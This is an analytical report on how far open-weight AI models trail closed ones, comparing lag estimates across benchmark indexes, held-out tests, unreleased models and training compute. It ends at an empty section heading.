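Mozilla puts the doubling time for closed models' time horizons at 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models' time horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models (2^0.8). Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours. These hours are out of date because Opus 4.6 was already seven months old when Mozilla published, but the ratio doesn't depend on them.

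The same lag means a larger gap when closed models improve faster. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. With a constant lag of 4.4 months, the formula gives:

| Pace of closed models | Doubling time | Ratio in task length |
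|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier estimate | 7 months | 1.5 |
| Mozilla's fit | 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 months | 2.3 |

As closed models sped up from the slowest pace to the fastest, open developers would have had to cut their lag from 4.4 months to about 2.3 to keep the ratio at 1.5. So a falling lag does not show that the capability gap is shrinking.

In Epoch's scores, the lag between open and closed models fell by more than half from May 2024 to early 2026, while the gap in points more than doubled. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, after about 14 months. It scored 125, and OpenAI's new GPT-4o scored 128. In early 2026 the lag was only four to six months, but the gap was 8 points.

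The ECI offers another way to estimate the ratio. When Epoch AI launched the index, it equated about 5 points with a doubling of task length. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is 1.6 doublings, so closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open models could. Epoch's interval of 7 to 11 points gives ratios from 2.6 to 4.6. By 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla's copy of Epoch's scores showed a gap of 5 points, which makes the ratio about two, close to Mozilla's 1.74. The 5-point conversion is rough and may have changed since the launch, so these ratios can distinguish twofold from tenfold but not 1.7 from 2.

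Mozilla's figures also imply that open-weight models could catch up with closed ones. Its doubling time is 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month and close the 0.8-doubling gap in about 11 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's, and small errors in either doubling time would move that date a lot. The forecast is a straight-line extrapolation, like the one Dborin used to arrive at 3 December.

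### Why the same model gets different lags

Three estimates of how far DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, trailed closed models range from about three and a half to 9.8 months. On the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used, it was 9.8 months behind. On Epoch's October 2025 scores it reached 132, a level closed models had first passed 105 days earlier with o1-mini and o1-preview. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counts V3 as a match for GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older.

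The lowest and highest of these figures differ mostly because they come from different tests. The Artificial Analysis index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, and models like V3, which don't reason at length before answering, do poorly on them. V3 looked much closer to the frontier on easier tests.

#### Disagreement over which closed models are better

The measured lag can also differ because indexes rank the closed models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on yaroslavvb's series because the first closed model to reach its score was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. On Epoch's index, Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.6, below Gemini 3 Pro, which was three months older and scored 153.5. An open model released in late April 2026 that matched Sonnet 4.6 on both would therefore have been about two months behind on yaroslavvb's series and about five months behind on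 Epoch's index.

CAISI, which put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind, included tests of hacking and abstract reasoning. The nine tests that Artificial Analysis lists for version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index cover areas such as banking customer service, scientific coding and graduate-level science questions, and none is devoted to hacking or abstract reasoning. CAISI's choice of tests is more relevant to someone who worries about cyberattacks.

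An index can even change while keeping the same name. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index also combines nine tests, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf among them, and neither was in version 4.1.1. Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 on version 5.0, according to Raschka, and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, but those scores can't be used to tell which model is better. Version 5.0 weights four categories equally, and Large 4's scores ranged from 13 for science to 41 for knowledge work, so different weights could easily change its rank.

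#### Benchmarks and their eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, 21 August 2026) that no single set of tests can measure models from every year. Benchmark designers try to distinguish between the models of their own time. Developers then improve their models on the benchmark until most of them score near the top, and it stops being useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same observation and links old and new tests statistically. Cloutier and colleagues instead split the period into three eras and use different tests for each.

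The tests for the early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, are school maths problems, short programming exercises and general knowledge questions. Those for the reasoning era, from 2024 to 2025, are harder maths competitions and expert-level questions. In the tests for the agentic era, which began in 2025, models work in a terminal, search the web and fix software. Each era's best result is set to 100, and the tests count equally in the average.

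On this measure, a closed developer opens a new gap at the start of each era, and open developers then close it. In mid-2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, a gap of 35.8 points. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an update to R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

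Cloutier and colleagues overstate the trend when they conclude that open developers catch up in half the time in each new era. The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but the fall from 8.5 to 6 is only about 30%, and GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Three eras also give only two falls to compare. And they measure the lag from an era's first leading closed model, which newer closed models have usually passed by the time an open model catches up.

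Still, the idea of eras helps explain why analysts disagree about the trend. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag was longest in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. *How far behind are open models?* finds the gap smallest in January 2025, with R1. The two models came out 25 days apart, but only R1 reasons at length before answering. Open models therefore appear to be catching up if the trend starts at V3, and falling behind or standing still if it starts at R1.

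#### Scores and practical use

On the agentic tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which would mean no lag behind Fable. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. In Mozilla's comparison of the two models, K3 ranks first in the field at building website interfaces, but Fable scores 86.6 to K3's 81.2 on a test of real software repairs. On expert-graded professional work, Fable leads by 92 Elo points. If the scale follows the chess convention, graders prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Companies selling the models ran most of these tests.

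Closed models' scores can mislead in the same way. Interconnects pointed out that Gemini 3 had outstanding benchmark results but hardly featured among the AI agents people were using. Kimi K2.6's lag of 153 days on Epoch's scores is measured from Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini's score overstates its ability and GPT-5.2 is the better match, the lag falls to 130 days, which is a small change compared with the differences of months between indexes.

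Mozilla adds that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a fallback model handling some requests. Its score may be lower than the underlying model's, so the estimated lag behind Anthropic's actual capabilities may be too short.

### The estimates side by side

Each row gives the lag as its source calculated it, so the rows differ in method as well as in date.

| Published | Source | Tests | Models or period | Lag |
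|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Separate benchmarks | Models since 2018 | About 12 months; 5 to 22 by task |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule; 8 points |
| May 2026 | Interconnects | Lambert's overall judgement | Best open and closed models | About 6 months |
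| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1 | 23 record-setting open models | 9.8 months at the peak, 2.2 at the lowest, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Dborin | 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks, one by one | Monthly averages | Just under 5 months, flat |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Separate tests for each era | First closed leaders of each era | 8.5 months for reasoning; 4.8 and 6 for agents |
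| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | Fitted trends | 4.4 months; 1.74 times the task length |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | IKEA furniture assembly | Ten months of models | About 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, best American open model | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

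## Held-out benchmarks and unreleased models: why the true lag may be longer

Epoch AI attached two warnings to its May 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. Open models tend to score worse on tests whose questions are private, and closed developers do not always release their best models. Either would make the true lag longer than four months. The lag on tests that include private questions is mostly six to ten months, which supports the first warning. The second is harder to measure because few outsiders have seen the unreleased models.

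### How training towards a test raises the score

A benchmark estimates a broad skill from a few hundred questions. If some of those questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. It also gets a fifth of the remaining 40% right, so it scores 68%. If closed models gain four points a month on that test, the extra eight points shorten the model's measured lag by two months, although it is no more capable.

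Developers can get a similar effect without the actual questions. According to Cloutier and colleagues, developers can easily raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building many practice tasks that closely mimic it and rewarding the model for solving them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American university admissions test. The student learns something, but the score rises faster than the student's general ability.

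Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of them tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry.

Closed developers do all of this too, and if both sides did it equally, the effects would roughly cancel. But Epoch AI thinks open developers plausibly do it more aggressively. One possible reason is that the big closed companies have more varied data and more business customers, whose complaints reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

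A held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public, prevents memorisation and makes close imitation harder. But developers prefer to train on tasks that a computer can grade, and those are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, including held-out ones. The lag on ordinary work could therefore be longer than any benchmark shows, though nobody has measured it well enough to say by how much.

### The lag on held-out benchmarks

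The spring 2026 analysis found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on eight held-out benchmarks, compared with four to six months on nine public ones. The held-out benchmarks included FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and METR's time horizons. The analysis measured the lag at each score level on each benchmark, which gave about 110 lags in all.

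In both groups the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so the growth is unlikely to be the result of a few unusual tests. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models made almost no difference to the lag after July 2024.

Secrecy probably does not explain the whole difference between the two groups. All three tests classed as reasoning were held-out, so open models may have done worse partly because those tests measure reasoning. The held-out tests are also not fully independent of one another, since two come from Epoch AI and two from the ARC Prize Foundation.

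Two further problems could make the held-out lag look too long. First, testers who want to protect their questions run open Chinese models through another hosting company rather than the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Second, closed developers have had some access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC tests pass through closed companies' services whenever someone tests those companies' models. If that access helped closed models, they reached each score level earlier than they otherwise would have. Choosing which lags to count also required judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions, and the analysts overruled some, always to include more data.

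### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, by running the weights on servers it rented. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science test.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of them were held out. One was PortBench, a program-rewriting test that CAISI built. The other was the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI-2, whose questions a few outside parties may have seen.

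| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
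| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows how both results could come from honest testing. On the six public tests outside hacking, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, consistent with DeepSeek's comparison. On the two held-out tests, V4 Pro averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 about 62%. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher on CAISI's IRT scale, which combines all the tests, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

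Training towards public tests may not explain the whole difference, because the hacking test was public and DeepSeek still trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on it. Both models also scored 90% or more on four of the six public tests, which left little room for a gap to show. Scores on FrontierScience were well below the maximum, and DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 there with 74%, but it may simply be good at science. Nine benchmarks are too few to tell whether DeepSeek was trained towards the tests or is just better at some skills than others.

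The held-out scores do not all imply an eight-month lag, either. DeepSeek's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 was about what the best closed models had reached in November 2025, five months before its release. Open-weight models took more than nine months to reach the lower levels, which Grok 4 was the first to pass in July 2025. The comparison is rough because CAISI averages over tasks instead of using the benchmark's official scoring.

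### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, instead matched the model's overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months (187 days).

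GLM-5.2's scores followed a similar pattern to DeepSeek's. It scored 97.8% on the Stanford maths test SMT 2025, against 95.7% for Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8% on PortBench, which is about the same as GLM-5.2 because each score has a margin of about five points.

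CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, which had counted for a fifth of the total in May and on which DeepSeek was far behind. GLM-5.2 may well be closer to the frontier than DeepSeek was, since it scored a little higher on most of the remaining tests, but we can't tell from the two CAISI figures how much closer.

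Kimi K3, unveiled a week after that assessment, prompted a much bolder one from Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had placed above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, and above Opus 4.8 for general text. Until then, Axios reported, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

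scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes and got very different results. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 computed from the results available that week. Both figures count from the day Moonshot unveiled the model, and counting from the day it published the weights adds 11 days. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

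Other early judgements were closer to the ECI figure. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically meant far more computation than Fable or Sol used on similar tests. Clark suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for benchmarks at the expense of its performance elsewhere. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, so this opinion deserves less weight than the FrontierMath score. CAISI has no figure for K3's overall lag. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, where K3 was well below the frontier.

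Epoch AI found a seven-month lag on furniture assembly in September, which fits the longer estimates. Developers probably had little reason to train their models for a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, whether or not they could see the photographs.

### Objections to CAISI's figures

The obvious objection to PortBench is that nobody outside CAISI can check it. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but it also stops DeepSeek or Z.ai from looking for faulty questions or checking whether the scoring favours other developers' models. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench in May, which would help outsiders assess the method but not the questions.

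CAISI also works for a government that wants American models to win. It is part of the Commerce Department, and the president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying "American AI dominates". Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. Under those conditions, even careful staff might find it easier to publish a long lag than a short one.

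CAISI answers that it committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them according to the results, which matters because dropping two or three tests after seeing the scores could change DeepSeek's measured lag by months. But committing in advance does not show that the original choice was neutral, because a tester who knows that American models are strong in software and hacking can include plenty of tests of both. One of CAISI's charts did select by result, comparing the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with those from CAISI's own set on which DeepSeek lagged. The eight-month figure comes from the whole set, so the chart does not affect it, but a reader who saw only the chart would get too harsh an impression of DeepSeek.

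CAISI's published results don't suggest a bias towards American models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 it reported that the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and beat OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on seven of eight tests. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, CAISI used instructions written by Z.ai. The scores would have been 5–10% lower without them.

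A more technical doubt is that CAISI gave models a fixed budget of text they could read and write per task, so an open model that needs more steps may run out of budget on a task it could have finished. All the models also worked through the same simple agent software. The budget limit makes sense for a company comparing costs, but an attacker willing to pay for more computing can ignore it.

The best reason to believe the lag is longer than four months is that analysts with no connection to the US government also found a longer lag. They estimated eight to ten months on held-out tests, and CAISI used only one of those tests, ARC-AGI-2. The exact length is much less certain, since adding or removing a single test changes the estimate.

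### Models that closed developers hold back

A company may finish training a model months before selling access to it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. scaling01 found in the documentation for Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff could use a version of the model starting on 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing their software. The general public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

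Let L be the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matches it. If the closed developer waited c days before releasing and the open developer waited o days, then

lag between finishing the two models = L + c − o.

The published estimates all measure the lag between public releases. They understate the distance between the developers whenever closed developers hold finished models longer before release than open-weight developers do. This is likely, since Moonshot and Z.ai are thought to spend less time on safety testing than Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker waiting for the weights can't use an open-weight model until it is released, so the relevant lag for them is the published lag plus the time the closed developer held its model before release.

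Cloutier and colleagues accept that closed developers hold models back before release, but argue that they have always done so, and that this therefore doesn't explain why open models now seem to catch up faster. By their figures, the delay shrank from 218 days for GPT-4 to about 114 for Mythos, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. But the lag has shrunk proportionally more, so including the delay now makes a bigger difference. Open developers took 16 months to match GPT-4, and adding 218 days makes that lag 45% longer. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, and adding 114 days would make that lag almost 80% longer, if Anthropic held that model back as long as Mythos. Two delays are too few to establish what is typical.

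This could more than triple a current estimate of the lag. Raschka counts a 64-day lag from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, because Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as K3.1 Pro on that index, the lag should be counted from 7 April and is 211 days. If it would have scored slightly lower, the lag is still 64 days.

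How often this happens depends on how much better the withheld models are. On CAISI's general tests, Mythos Preview was hardly ahead of public models. It scored 80.1% on PortBench to GPT-5.5's 78.0%, and 89.6% on SWE-Bench Verified to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. scaling01 puts it at about 161 on the ECI (interval 158 to 166), when the best public model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159. Mythos Preview's clear lead was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. So the bias in the spring of 2026 was probably small for general ability, but it was much larger for hacking, the skill that denial is meant to keep from attackers.

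scaling01 thinks the bias has grown since then. By this account, uncertainty over the rules for releasing frontier models led Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back much larger models that they had presumably already trained, and K3 seemed to catch up only because of that. This was partly guesswork in July, though Fable 5.1, which scaling01 named as one of the withheld models, did come out at the start of September.

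Past lags cannot show how long an open model will take to match a withheld one. By extending each company's trend on the ECI, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, about eight and a half to nine months after Mythos appeared. A single trend line through the best Chinese models gave March 2027, or 11 months. K3.1 Pro may have beaten these forecasts. Seven months after Mythos appeared, it passed Fable 5, which scores about one point below Mythos on the ECI. But it did so on the Artificial Analysis index, which has tended to give open models shorter lags than the ECI has.

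### Whether the lag is shrinking

The published series point in three directions:

| Series | Tests | Period | Trend in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2024 to June 2026 | Falls from 9.8 months to between 2 and 3.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | New tests for each era | 2024 to 2026 | Falls from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 |
| AISI, reported by Clark | Hacking | 2025 to July 2026 | Falls from 6–10 months to 4–7 |
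| Dborin | 18 benchmarks, averaged | To June 2026 | Flat at just under 5 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | July 2024 to November 2026 | No clear trend; average 3 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Nine public, eight held-out | January 2025 to spring 2026 | Rises on both groups |
| scaling01 | ECI, Chinese against American models | To July 2026 | No catch-up on current trends |

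The choice of test explains much of this. scaling01 fitted trends to both indexes in the same week and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have improved fastest at these skills. The ECI includes more mathematics and gives more credit for hard tests. Dborin's average is flat for a similar reason, because it gives coding no more weight than any other subject.

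Held-out questions explain why some lags are longer than others, but not why the lag grew after January 2025. It grew on the nine public benchmarks as well as on the eight held-out ones.

The rising series starts at R1's low point instead of V3's peak, and it also ends before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's shorter lag for 2026 depends partly on GLM-5.2, and Raschka's shortest lag is for K3.1 Pro. If those models do as well on held-out tests as on public ones, the rise since R1 may have ended in the summer of 2026.

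Measuring the lag at every score level also gives longer lags than measuring it only at a model's best score. When Kimi K2.5 beat earlier open models on ARC-AGI-2, it closed a gap of about ten months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks counted the full ten months, even though K2.5 trailed the frontier by less than that overall.

The evidence for a shorter lag is good for coding and agent work, and fairly good for hacking. For general ability, the lag has probably been between four and ten months since early 2025. Results on public tests suggest the lower end of that range, and results on held-out tests suggest the upper end. In July, thezvi judged that K3 trailed by fewer months than earlier open models had, "but the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improve more each month.

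## The lag in training compute, and how open developers catch up with less

Analysts can also measure the lag in training compute, separately from benchmark scores. For GPT-4, both lags were 16 months, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched its abilities and exceeded its training compute. The two lags have since diverged. Open developers have stayed within months of the frontier on benchmarks, but up to early 2026 their leading models used less training compute than GPT-4.

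### Epoch's compute estimates

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to its benchmark scores. It writes 2.1e25 FLOP for 21 followed by 24 zeros.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute | ECI score | Epoch's confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | 126 | Likely |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | 128 | None given |
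| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 0.16 | 132 | None given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 1.6 | 142 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | Open | May 2025 | 4.0e24 | 0.19 | 142 | Confident |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 24 | 147 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 3.1 | 150 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 0.28 | 148 | Likely |

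The rows for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 come from Epoch's October 2025 table, which had no confidence labels and used an earlier version of the index. The other rows come from the May 2026 table. Epoch labels even models for which it has no compute figure, so a label probably describes the whole entry.

The estimates for open models are generally better, because their developers often publish what is needed to calculate them. A common approximation is

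training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four more to learn from it. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0e24 FLOP, which is also Epoch's figure.

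Closed developers seldom publish either number. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware OpenAI used and how long training took, and marks the result as low-precision. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it partly worked backwards from benchmark scores. An estimate made that way can't be used to study how compute relates to scores, because it already assumes a relationship between them.

### The compute lag and the benchmark lag

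Release matching works for compute as well as for scores. Kimi K2.5 used 5.8e24 FLOP, and the first closed model to use at least that much was GPT-4, 34 months earlier. On the ECI, the same model was 173 days behind. DeepSeek-V3 was 21 months behind in compute and about three and a half months behind in score. Llama 3.1 405B was only about seven months behind in compute by this rule, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first closed model to use more. (The 16 months above is the time open developers took to pass GPT-4 in particular.)

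Meta had already run a training job more than six times as large as Kimi K2.5's. After Llama 3.1, the leading open models came from companies that trained on less compute, and the compute lag grew with every month that this continued. The 34-month lag for Kimi K2.5 therefore does not mean that open developers needed that long to assemble the chips.

The gap in compute is large even without Epoch's speculative figures. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 used about an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and scored the same. By the speculative figures, GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored less than two points higher, while xAI's Grok 4 used 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Even if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used nearly nine times as much.

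Even among closed models, compute does not determine ability. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher. So the compute lag is a poor guide to the ability of the models attackers can download.

### Kimi K3 and the newest open models

Epoch's May 2026 table predates Kimi K3, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, so it has no compute estimates for them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, doesn't give training compute either, but the Moonshot AI model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, which is enough to estimate a rough range. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens as K2, the formula gives 9.7e24 FLOP, a little under half of GPT-4's compute. If it kept the same number of tokens for each active parameter, it trained K3 on about 50 trillion tokens and used 3.1e25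 FLOP, about one and a half times GPT-4's compute. Both assumptions are guesses, and neither estimate includes the later stages of training.

K3 could therefore be the first leading open model since Llama 3.1 405B to use more training compute than GPT-4. thezvi thinks K3's size accounts for many of its gains, and that it may perform in practice about as well as one would expect of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On that view, Moonshot caught up partly by building a bigger model.

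Estimates for the closed models that K3 competes with are guesswork. A commenter on thezvi's post inferred from Anthropic's prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 about 1.3 trillion, six and twelve times as many as K3 has. The same commenter's first guess for K3 was 65 billion, more than a third too low, even though K3's design was partly public. If the estimate for Opus is right, the compute gap could be much larger than sixfold. To get the best model for a given amount of compute, a developer increases the data in step with the parameters, so compute rises with the square of the parameter count.

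That rule fits open models poorly because their developers use much more data per parameter. Epoch AI found that recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study found to be best. Kimi K2 used 484 tokens per active parameter, about 24 times the study's ratio. Such a model takes more compute to train than a larger one of equal ability, but less to run.

### Better algorithms and published methods

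Much of the fall in compute since Llama 3.1 comes from a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model's parameters into many blocks, or experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion. Epoch's figure for Llama implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, almost exactly as many as Moonshot used for K2, so nearly all of the 13-fold difference in compute comes from K2's smaller number of active parameters. K2 still scored about seven points higher on the ECI.

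Other improvements help a model learn more from each token or get more out of each operation. Moonshot trained K2 with a modified optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of text, because it lets the model learn more from the same number of tokens. For K3, it redesigned the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, and let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. It also used a sparser mixture of experts. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot claims that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, measured by improvement for a given amount of compute.

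Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given score, but they don't by themselves explain how open developers catch up, because closed developers can read Moonshot's papers too. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tests every explanation on the principle that a method helps a follower close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. By Ho's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If both sides become twice as efficient, that ratio stays the same.

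A shortage of compute pushes developers to take risks on methods that save it, and DeepSeek has produced several that others adopted. But the shortage also makes better methods harder to develop, because testing whether a method works at scale takes compute. Ho notes that the Transformer (the architecture behind current language models), the scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Junior researchers also earn more at the leading developers, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

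### Copying a known result

A follower knows that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader got it, so it wastes less effort on ideas that fail. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the broad design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it used about half the compute.

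Reasoning models are the case closest to the present question. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Epoch estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the catching up in each era they study to this kind of copying, helped by distillation.

Copying the leader should save a follower the most compute on experiments, which use far more than the final training run of a released model. If a follower could skip those experiments, final runs would make up a larger share of its compute than of the leader's. Epoch AI tested this with MiniMax and found that, excluding video models, final runs took about 12% of its research and development compute (90% interval 6% to 24%), similar to OpenAI's share. So MiniMax still seems to need many experiments of its own. This evidence is limited to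 one company, though, and including the video models would raise its share well above 12%.

Copying also takes time, since even a developer who understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept advancing. Closed developers learn from open ones too, and hire their researchers. Ho concludes that copying helps but does not make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

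### Post-training

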